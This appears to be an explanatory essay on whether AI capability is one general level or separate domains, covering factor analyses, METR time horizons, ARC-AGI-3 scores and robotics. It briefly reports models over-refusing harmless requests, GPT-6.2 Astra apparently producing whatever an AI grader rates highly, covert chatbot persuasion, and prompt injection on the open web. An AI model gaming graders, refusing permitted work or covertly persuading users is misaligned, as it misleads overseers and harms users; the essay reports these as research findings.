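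Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 between tests in the same category. The small gap favours treating capability as a single level. But Epoch warns that tests covering many years of models will correlate highly almost regardless of what they measure, while tests limited to recent models may rank them differently. A single level is therefore most useful for distinguishing models released years apart, such as in 2023 and 2026, and release dates could also distinguish those.

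### What the tests leave out

A factor can only summarize the tests that went into it, and most of these tests use text and have answers that are easy to check. Zhu left out the only test with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. These tables include almost no tests of persuasion or of projects that last for weeks.

The general factor covers some unusual tests but not others. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, in which models choose the missing picture in a grid of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a close one is unlikely.

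Creative work is another partial exception. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of tasks, ranging from brainstorming to humour. A single creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across six areas, but overall creativity scores correlated only 0.55 with a reasoning test and 0.62 with MMLU-Pro. The latter means that knowledge rankings account for about 38% of the variation in creativity rankings, though noise in the scores probably explains part of the remainder. Results from the creative tasks alone would show one strong factor, but not that it is only loosely tied to other abilities. A table that contains only maths, science and coding could have the same limitation.

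The evidence on robots counts more strongly against a single capability level. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took nine open models that handle images and text, added a small component for controlling a robot arm, and trained them all in the same way. General test scores correlated well with performance in one simulated environment, Calvin, but had no apparent relationship with performance in the other two, SimplerEnv and Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last of the nine in Calvin, first in SimplerEnv and second in Libero. General training still helped, since models trained from scratch did far worse in Calvin and SimplerEnv. These were small models in simulators, and frontier models on physical robots might behave differently.

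In the experiments in *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), frontier models failed most of the time when they had to give the 3D position of a robot's gripper directly, and using a stronger model with more reasoning did not solve the problem. They did much better when they described the next step in words and left the motion to a specialized model. Some could also write code that called 3D vision tools. General ability can therefore help a robot a great deal, but it is not the same as motor control.

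The method does not produce one dominant factor from every set of tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, for 134 models on eight safety tests, one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on another. These tests mostly measure how companies have trained models to behave, so the results are not evidence against a general level of capability. They do make the strong factor in capability tests more meaningful, because the method could have failed to find one.

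### Differences between models and between futures

Even with perfect data, a strong correlation between coding and science performance among today's models wouldn't show that coding can't advance far ahead of science in the future. Rich towns spend more than poor ones on both schools and roads, so the two kinds of spending correlate, but any one town could still move money from roads to schools.

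Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Today's scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only in the contingent world could a change in what companies pay for produce a very different mix of abilities.

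The history of AI provides evidence for both separate domains and a single capability level. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialized systems on many language tasks at once.

Comparisons of models also suggest that both explanations are partly right. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose strongly with a model's size, while most of the test-specific factors barely changed. Models that used a chat format, which usually indicates training to follow instructions, scored much higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and lower on one specific to a test of reasoning about stories, though the second effect was less consistent. Burnell and colleagues found that models with instruction training tended to be better at reasoning and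 worse at language modelling. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the training at random, but they suggest that making models larger raises most abilities together, while targeted training changes their relative strengths.

Krakauer's table includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, but these companies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. They train similar kinds of networks on overlapping internet text and aim for high scores on the same tests. The table therefore can't show whether AI performance would reduce to one factor if most of the money had gone to robotics or biology.

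### Predicting unseen tests

The best argument for a single level is that it predicts results not used to calculate it. Zhu hid each test of paid work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with linear methods but disappeared with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Anyone who wants a separate track for paid work has to weigh its extra complexity against a gain of about four percentage points.

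Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to relate scores on simpler tests to performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. The same relationship accurately predicted how well GPT-4, a much stronger model, would do on the agent tasks. However, they used several components, and programming ability was especially important, so the result supports a short capability profile at least as much as a single level.

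Kearns hid whole tasks and, for each one, tried to predict the top fifth of scores from the rest. Predictions based on five factors had about a third of the squared error of predictions based on model size alone. This again shows that a few numbers can summarize a great deal, but the predictions used five factors rather than one.

These successes make a single level a reasonable default for forecasting how the next models will do on tests like the current ones. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar domains, because whenever Zhu hid one test of paid work, the other three were still among the 11 used for the prediction. Zhu did not try predicting with all four hidden at once, which is harder.

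The predictions also depend on developers continuing to work on everything. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to improving models by training them on more kinds of task. But in a contingent world, each gain on each test requires spending, so broad progress would last only as long as growth and investment could fund it.

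## How far apart the domains are and how fast each is moving

Factor analysis can show whether the models that are best at coding are also best at science, but not how far a model's coding is ahead of its science, because standardizing the scores removes differences in average score between tests. If every model were excellent at coding and very poor at controlling robots, the analysis would still find one strong factor as long as the better coders were also slightly better with robots. To measure the distance between domains, researchers need a standard that is independent of the models' own scores, and they usually choose human performance.

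### Profiles measured against people

Morris and colleagues proposed a jaggedness index, J, which is the spread of a model's scores measured in human standard deviations. It summarizes a profile with one entry per task, so the tasks have to be chosen first. They can be based on cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists have sorted into ten to twenty broad categories, but you can't tell from a high memory score what work a model can do. Practical skills, which include tracks such as coding and robotics, are easier to interpret, but lists of them can be very long. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A profile can also use the tasks people give to AI, though these change as prices and habits change.

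J also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the DeepMind team's Gemini example, the human average in maths came from experts. If it came from ordinary adults instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths figure would almost certainly hit the cap of 3, raising J from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

The cap causes a more serious problem now that AI can outdo everyone in some domains. Suppose a model's maths is 5 standard deviations above the human average and its robotics is exactly average. A year later, maths has risen to 10 and robotics to 1, so the gap has grown from 5 to 9. But with both maths scores capped at 3, the gap appears to shrink from 3 to 2, and J falls from 1.5 to 1. The team also mentions a method based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

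J also doesn't show which domain is ahead. A model that is 2 standard deviations above people in coding and level with them in science has a J of 1, as does a model with the reverse results. Two scenarios could have the same J every year but different leading domains, so a writer who wants separate tracks needs the whole profile.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives full profiles of two models across ten abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analyses of human test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a maximum score of 100%.

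| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, maths and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, while three abilities made no progress. The table shows when an ability is missing, but not how far another exceeds the human level. GPT-5 already scores the full 10 in maths, so a later model that proves new theorems would score the same. The total also leaves out physical abilities, as Google DeepMind's ladder does.

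### The average and the minimum

GPT-5's average score across the domains is 57%. By that measure, AI was more than halfway to AGI in 2025 and had doubled its score in two years. GPT-5's lowest domain score is 0%, so measuring by the minimum would show no progress toward AGI and no improvement on GPT-4.

The average and the minimum can also rank systems in opposite orders. A system that scores 9 in coding, 9 in science and 0 in memory has a higher average (6) than a system that scores 5 in all three, but a lower minimum (0 rather than 5). The average is a fair summary when people can split up the work and give the system only the parts it does well, but the minimum is fairer when one system has to do a job that needs every ability. For example, an AI that forgets each day's results can't run a year-long laboratory project, however good it is at maths.

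Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the average and the minimum with a single formula:

M = ( (1/n) · Σ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

The sᵢ are the n scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as p falls. M approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the scores' product) as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

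The 24% depends heavily on the number Fourati substitutes for GPT-5's score of 0 for storing memories. A substitute is needed because a single 0 makes the geometric mean 0. Fourati uses a tiny positive number, which gives a geometric mean of 16%, while 1% would give a geometric mean of about 39%. Fourati points out that 24% is closer than the average is to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support for the 24%, because there is no established relationship between the two scales.

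The formula is more useful for showing how the choice of summary affects a story about progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in storing memories, where its score rises from 0 to 30%. This adds 3 points to the average but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 54%. The same improvement could therefore appear in a scenario as a small step or a sudden leap.

### Different domains in minutes

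Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 covers only two points in time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates both how far apart domains are and how fast each is moving. It applies the time horizon measure to domains beyond METR's own software and research tasks.

METR used nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people, rather than running new experiments. Some had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones, and METR fitted its usual curve to those. Others had only an overall percentage for each model. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length as it does on its own tasks, where each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and looked for the horizon that would produce the published percentage.

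Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 10-minute, 40-minute and 160-minute tasks. An AI with a 40-minute horizon should complete 77% of the short tasks, half of the medium ones and 23% of the long ones, for an average of 50%. A score of 50% therefore implies a 40-minute horizon. A score of 73% implies 160 minutes, and 82% implies 320 minutes, twice as long as the longest task in the benchmark. Many of METR's estimates are extrapolations of this kind.

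On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method. The human times for other benchmarks are rough. For one maths competition, METR estimated how contestants should divide three hours among 15 questions. For another benchmark, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself. METR also treated tasks as longer if people often failed them. People succeeded on 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests operating a computer by looking at its screen, so METR counted each one as 38% longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises METR's software horizons by 28% to 47%.

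| Domain | 50% time horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Video understanding has no meaningful time horizon because questions about longer videos are only slightly harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability. METR suspects that a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than a question about a short one.

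METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its choice of domains made that result more likely. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so it is also easier to train models on them, and researchers may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. Elsewhere, METR says it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

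### A constant delay and a catch-up

If the time horizons in two domains double at the same pace, the ratio and the delay between them stay the same. With a doubling time of four months, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 21 to 27 months behind. This agrees with METR's statement that computer use was about two years behind the intellectual domains.

The gap in hours grows even when the ratio stays constant. If software advanced from 100 minutes to 100 hours and computer use stayed 50 times shorter, computer use would go from 2 minutes to 2 hours, and the gap would grow from 98 minutes to 98 hours. A scenario writer can represent this by giving computer use the level that software had two years earlier. A fixed lag doesn't suit driving, which improves at a different pace.

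A domain that starts far behind can overtake another if it doubles more often. The time this takes is:

months to catch up = log₂(B / A) / (1/a − 1/b)

If a computer-use horizon of 1.8 minutes doubles every 4 months and a driving figure of 93 minutes doubles every 20 months, driving starts about 52 times ahead, or 5.7 doublings. Computer use gains a quarter of a doubling each month and driving a twentieth, so the gap closes by a fifth of a doubling per month. Computer use catches up after about 28 months, when both are a little over four hours.

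Counting from March 2025, computer use would catch up in July 2027. That date depends mostly on how fast computer use improves. It would take 20 months to catch up if it doubled every three months, and 49 if it doubled every six. A twofold error in either starting level would move the date by only five months. METR had reason to be unsure of both the level and the speed, because OSWorld gave only an overall score for each model.

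The doubling time may also not be steady. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length goes from about 2 to 30 minutes. At the assumed pace, models would take about 16 months to get from 1.8 to 30 minutes on computer use. If difficulty changes as little there, models could cross that range much faster and catch up sooner. The data covered only software, so nobody knows whether this holds for computer use.

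The two lines also measure different things. The computer-task line uses a 50% success rate, while for driving METR points to the average time between failures as a valid measure. When both lines reach four hours, an AI can complete half of all four-hour computer tasks, and a car drives four hours on average before something goes wrong. AI is therefore not necessarily equally good at both when the lines cross.

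### Software and AI research in late 2026

Software remains among the most advanced domains. The longest time horizon of a public model on METR's checkable tasks is now about 15 times what it was in April 2025. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. In cybersecurity, models in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* completed about half of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Models are further behind on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, they did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

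OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work that the company's own researchers hand to coding agents, which is closer to a real job than a benchmark is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finish without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
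| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each band roughly converts these four numbers into time horizons. This would put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It doubled about every five months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's checkable tasks. The October horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that public models reach on those tasks. Naam, who used 80% success, also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

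Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the growth figures in either direction. If researchers gave stronger agents harder work, the figures understate the agents' improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers became better at choosing what to delegate, in which case the figures overstate it.

Capabilities are also uneven within AI research. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. If the tasks were equally long and success fell with length as on METR's tests, this would correspond to a 16-fold difference in time horizon. The lengths may well have differed, so this figure is only rough. But it suggests that an "AI research"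 track could hide gaps almost as large as the one between software and computer use.

Agents may also be weaker at generating research ideas, though that gap may be closing. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the report criticized the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

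Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company's agents are better. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks that people had already decided to delegate.

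### Mathematics and natural science

AI models have become too good at mathematics for the tests used in 2025. That year, they reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad, as OpenAI noted when introducing a benchmark of scientific research. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. In a note on the algorithm that month, the mathematician David Harvey described n log n as widely believed to be the best possible.

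A time horizon can't express this level of ability, because no one can time people on a problem that none of them had solved. First-attempt accuracy also matters less in a field where people and software can check an argument before anyone relies on it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released the October results with formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others.

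In theoretical physics, the time a task takes a human is still a usable unit for measuring AI capability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and the model got the right final answer on 49. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, while the model's answers cost under $3 each on average. Several answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Since the model failed only one problem, the test can't show how much longer or harder a calculation it could manage. The problems were also well defined, so the test didn't measure the ability to choose what to calculate.

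The percentage for protein design is much lower. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% doesn't measure the general model alone. There is also no human score to compare it with, since people normally use specialized models for this work too.

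### Persuasion

AI is ahead of human experts at some kinds of persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than survey answers, because people may say they have changed their minds without acting differently.

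How much a chatbot changes people's opinions depends heavily on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21.

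This result doesn't justify giving AI a high level for open persuasion and a low level for covert persuasion, because capability here is relative to people, and a person limited to occasional remarks over eight weeks might do no better. The result is more useful to scenario writers estimating how chatbots will affect elections. A high level on the persuasion track doesn't by itself mean that everyday conversations with AI will swing many votes.

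These studies also don't show how fast AI is improving, because they compare AI with people, or one way of using AI with another, at a single time. The writer can start a track for persuasion above the level of human experts, but has to guess its slope.

### Computers, cars and robots

METR's 2025 estimates can serve as starting points for computer use and driving. If both had kept their earlier pace from March 2025 to November 2026, the time horizon for computer use would have risen from 1.8 minutes to about an hour, and the one for driving would have doubled. METR's results on checkable software tasks suggest a much larger gain than driving's over a similar period. These are extrapolations, and the computer-use figure is especially uncertain as a basis for a scenario set in 2027, because over 20 months a moderate error in the doubling time can become a large error in the level.

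Robots can now be very reliable at a single physical job. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described robots that folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate. They completed 778 folds, which implies about seven failures. The developers attribute this to a strong general model, further trained on failures that appear only when a robot repeats a job many times in the real world. They also say the model can learn new behaviours from a single demonstration.

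This is evidence against leaving robotics at the bottom of every scenario, but it covers only one family of tasks. A 99.1% rate on shirts doesn't predict how well a household robot would cope with stairs, children and unfamiliar kitchens. It also doesn't measure how fast robotics is improving. A writer could reasonably assume slow or fast progress over the next two years, which is a good reason to try both.

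### Percentages with different meanings

GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of physics calculations, robots folded 99.1% of garments, and 11% of protein designs bound to their targets. These success rates can't be compared on one scale, because tasks differ in how much failure they can tolerate. A laboratory can test a hundred protein designs and discard the 89 that fail, so an 11% success rate may be very useful. A laundry could tolerate one failed fold in a hundred, but a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred would be unusable.

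Lewis makes a general version of this argument. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could transform the field, and further increases would matter much less. A small increase in a score can represent a huge gain in ability, or the reverse, so scores can't show that maths improved twice as much as robotics.

The time people take to do a task is the best common unit available for comparing domains. It works for software, much of computer use, and calculations that people can do, but not for unsolved problems, questions about videos, or persuasion, where a longer conversation isn't necessarily a harder task. Price doesn't work as a substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between how much a job paid and how often OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

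When domains share no unit of measurement, comparing AI with people gives a rough ranking, provided the people have similar expertise in each domain. But the physics study compared AI with world experts and the persuasion study with champions and professionals, while METR timed contractors who were new to each task. A scenario writer can still describe each domain in its own terms, such as "solves day-long physics calculations" or "folds garments with one failure in a hundred", and advance it at its own pace. Scores from 0 to 10 are easier to plot, but treating a 7 in physics as equal to a 7 in robotics is only the writer's judgment.

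## Why some domains advance faster, and whether the gaps will close

After setting each domain's starting level, a scenario writer has to decide how fast it rises, which depends partly on why some domains fell behind. If household robots are poor only because nobody has spent much on them, more investment could close the gap within a few years. But if they need data that only years of physical work can provide, the gap could remain when the scenario ends.

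### Answers a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, such as writing code that can be tested or solving maths problems with known answers, because a computer can check as many attempts as the developer likes. Business strategies can't be scored this way because their results take years to appear.

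*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a series of reasoning tests, describes a training loop that can produce millions of examples. A developer asks a model to invent and solve tasks of a certain kind, keeps the solutions that a checker accepts, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to them. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its own earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on a lot of ARC material, but it doesn't show that Google ran the loop.

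The foundation concludes that reasoning models can automate a domain if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model, fits this. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. One would expect this pattern if training rewards what a grader can measure, though the evidence is mostly users' impressions.

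### Data, mistakes and money

Text and code exist in enormous quantities and are easy to copy. No comparable record exists of how hands grip, push and fold, so a robotics company has to collect much of its data by running robots, as the developers of the clothes-folding robots did.

The same shortage affects some software. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to learn from real failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Narayanan expects much of this learning to happen inside organizations doing real work, which limits how fast it can go.

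Narayanan treats the consequences of errors as a separate cause. He found research tools more useful than shopping agents because a mistake in a research report wastes some of the reader's time, while a shopping agent's mistake costs the user money. By itself, this explains where people use AI better than it explains what AI can do. But it also affects capability, because a system can learn by trial and error only where people can tolerate the errors. They can tolerate a coding agent failing ten thousand times on a test server, but not a car crashing that often.

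Progress also depends on what developers choose to work on. Gathering knowledge of a domain and building checkers for it is expensive, so the ARC Prize Foundation expects automation to spread first to areas where companies can assemble the data, computing power and labour and still make a profit. A model may therefore be weak in an area because its developer prioritized others. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models nice to work with, and promised to prioritize this in the next releases. If those models are much nicer to work with, the weakness was probably not hard to fix.

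### Unwritten context and physical skill

Some work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Toner contrasts a code base, which anyone can paste into a model as text, with the job of a colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. None of this requires exceptional intellect, but most of the knowledge isn't available for a model to read. Toner also suspects that a system built to handle Georgetown's finances would be little use at another university.

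Perception and movement are easy for people but hard for machines, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. Moravec's evolutionary explanation implies that humans set a very high standard for seeing and walking but a fairly low one for algebra. Toner's example is a group of 2024 models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to determine whether two lines crossed once or twice.

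The paradox explains machines' initial strengths and weaknesses better than it predicts how fast they will improve. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. A gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well robots would work in kitchens or on building sites. But Astra is a general-purpose model, so such models can evidently learn physical skills.

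### Toner's case that unevenness will last

In the October 2025 talk, Toner's first reason for uneven progress is that some tasks are harder to verify than others. Her examples include business strategy and arranging a child's summer camps, which means juggling dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going. Parents don't need to be geniuses to do this, but it is hard to turn into a reward signal. Her second reason is that some tasks depend on unwritten context, as in the Georgetown example.

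The third reason is that some settings contain adversaries. Everyone in a laboratory wants the AI assistant to succeed, but an agent on the open web meets people who want it to fail and who may plant instructions in the pages it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Armed forces face enemies with even stronger motives. The same model can therefore be dependable in one industry and unsafe in another.

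Physical work advances last, and Toner argues that some jobs that look like desk work also depend on it. An event planner can do most of the job online but will do it worse without visiting the venue. Some materials research suits today's robots because a machine can mix the powders and measure the result. But in the laboratory where Toner's husband works as a chemist, people build a part, find that it doesn't quite fit and work out why. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could give the advice an experienced colleague can give over a video call. She makes a similar point about relationships, arguing that chatting with one person by text is very different from managing a video call full of people who want different things.

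Some of these reasons are more durable than others. Better robots and more data could gradually remove the physical one, and companies could record more of what their staff know. The argument about adversaries may last longest, because attackers will also have better AI, and a defence that works against their current methods may fail against new ones.

Toner allows that AI may be very disruptive long before it beats humans at most or all things, and that it may eventually do so. She objects to skipping ahead to that outcome and ignoring the order in which abilities arrive. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she says she isn't certain that unevenness will persist. If it does, she thinks it makes a very fast takeoff less likely, such as one in which an automated researcher achieves ten years of progress in six months.

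### The case that the gaps will close

The simplest reply to Toner is that the weak domains are behind but nothing is blocking them. Computer use supports this, since in 2025 it was about two years behind software but improving at a similar pace. That is evidence against any special barrier to operating a computer, but if the pace stays similar, computer use will remain about two years behind.

A stronger reply is that skills transfer between domains. Cotra asks whether training on games, code and simulations, where data are plentiful, could carry over to domains where data are scarce. She worries that AI companies will build a system that learns new tasks from very few examples, relying almost entirely on simulations and use inside the company. Real-world abilities could then arrive close together and with little warning. Narayanan agreed that significant transfer from games to open-ended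 tasks would count against his view.

The third reply is that AI will do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses, an idea central to the plot of the scenario *AI 2027*. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, lists possible obstacles: people have to check AI's work for errors, AI may lack the judgement to choose good experiments, and some lessons may come only from physical experiments or from putting a system into a real organization. The gains from using AI to improve AI were small when she spoke in May 2025. Google had used its AlphaEvolve system, which runs on Gemini, to speed up the training of a Gemini model by about 1%.

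Judgement may be becoming less of an obstacle. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a record on TasteVal, a test of experimental research taste, though he thinks the test may mostly measure experimental design, and others have found serious problems with the test. The need to learn from the real world seems harder to remove. If robotics lacks data, a thousand automated researchers will still need robots to collect it, or a simulation good enough to replace the robots.

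### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of these arguments because its designers built it around something that people did easily and AI did very badly. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The score combines the levels completed with the number of moves used, and 100% means matching people who are seeing the games for the first time.

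The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% at the launch in March to 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. ARC Prize published the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Mowshowitz quotes its November scores.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | 0.51% | No verified score |
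| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | No verified score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In September's standard setup, a model could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In the September tests, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

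Part of the original gap came from the test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3 after it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. No frontier model had got past the first level of one of the benchmark's games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the same model completed all six levels of that game once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. A scenario writer who had treated the July leaderboard as a measure of AI's ability to explore would have set that track far too low.

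Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, went further without retraining any model. Their software has the model write its theory of a game as a program. It then checks the theory by replaying every earlier move through the program, uses the program to search for a plan, and stops carrying out the plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the 25 public games, four model configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic setup, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with this software. When the team made Claude Opus 4.8 write its theories in prose instead, its score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 58.8%. Skill at coding therefore made up for much of the models' weakness at exploring unfamiliar places, a kind of transfer that the optimists predicted.

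It is less clear how far this transfer extends. The games are Python programs with a few controls and a definite signal for success, so a short program can describe them almost perfectly. Nobody can write a program that reproduces a hospital that accurately. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the September result impressive but expects performance to be best in verifiable domains, with plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. Results on ARC-AGI-3 can't resolve that disagreement, because it is a verifiable domain.

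Targeted effort may also explain some of the jump. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data end before the benchmark's release have scored at most 30% in its basic setup. Those models are older and might have done worse anyway, but later ones may also have trained on similar games. Prize money also attracted specialists outside the big companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the year's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

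Some evidence suggests that the skill extends beyond one benchmark. DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, appeared in August, and its creators reported that the strongest model won 71.4% of the games. Zeng and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic setup and all 21 with their software. The games are still puzzles with exact feedback, but their designers made them independently of ARC-AGI-3.

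### Crashing waves or rising tides

Games show how much one weak ability can change in eight months. For ordinary work, the broadest evidence comes from MIT. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two patterns of automation. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, success rates increase gradually on many tasks at once.

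The researchers started with a US government database of job tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the worker's time. GPT-5 wrote a short, realistic example of each task. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced answers, and workers with experience in the occupation rated them from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The analysis covers 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings.

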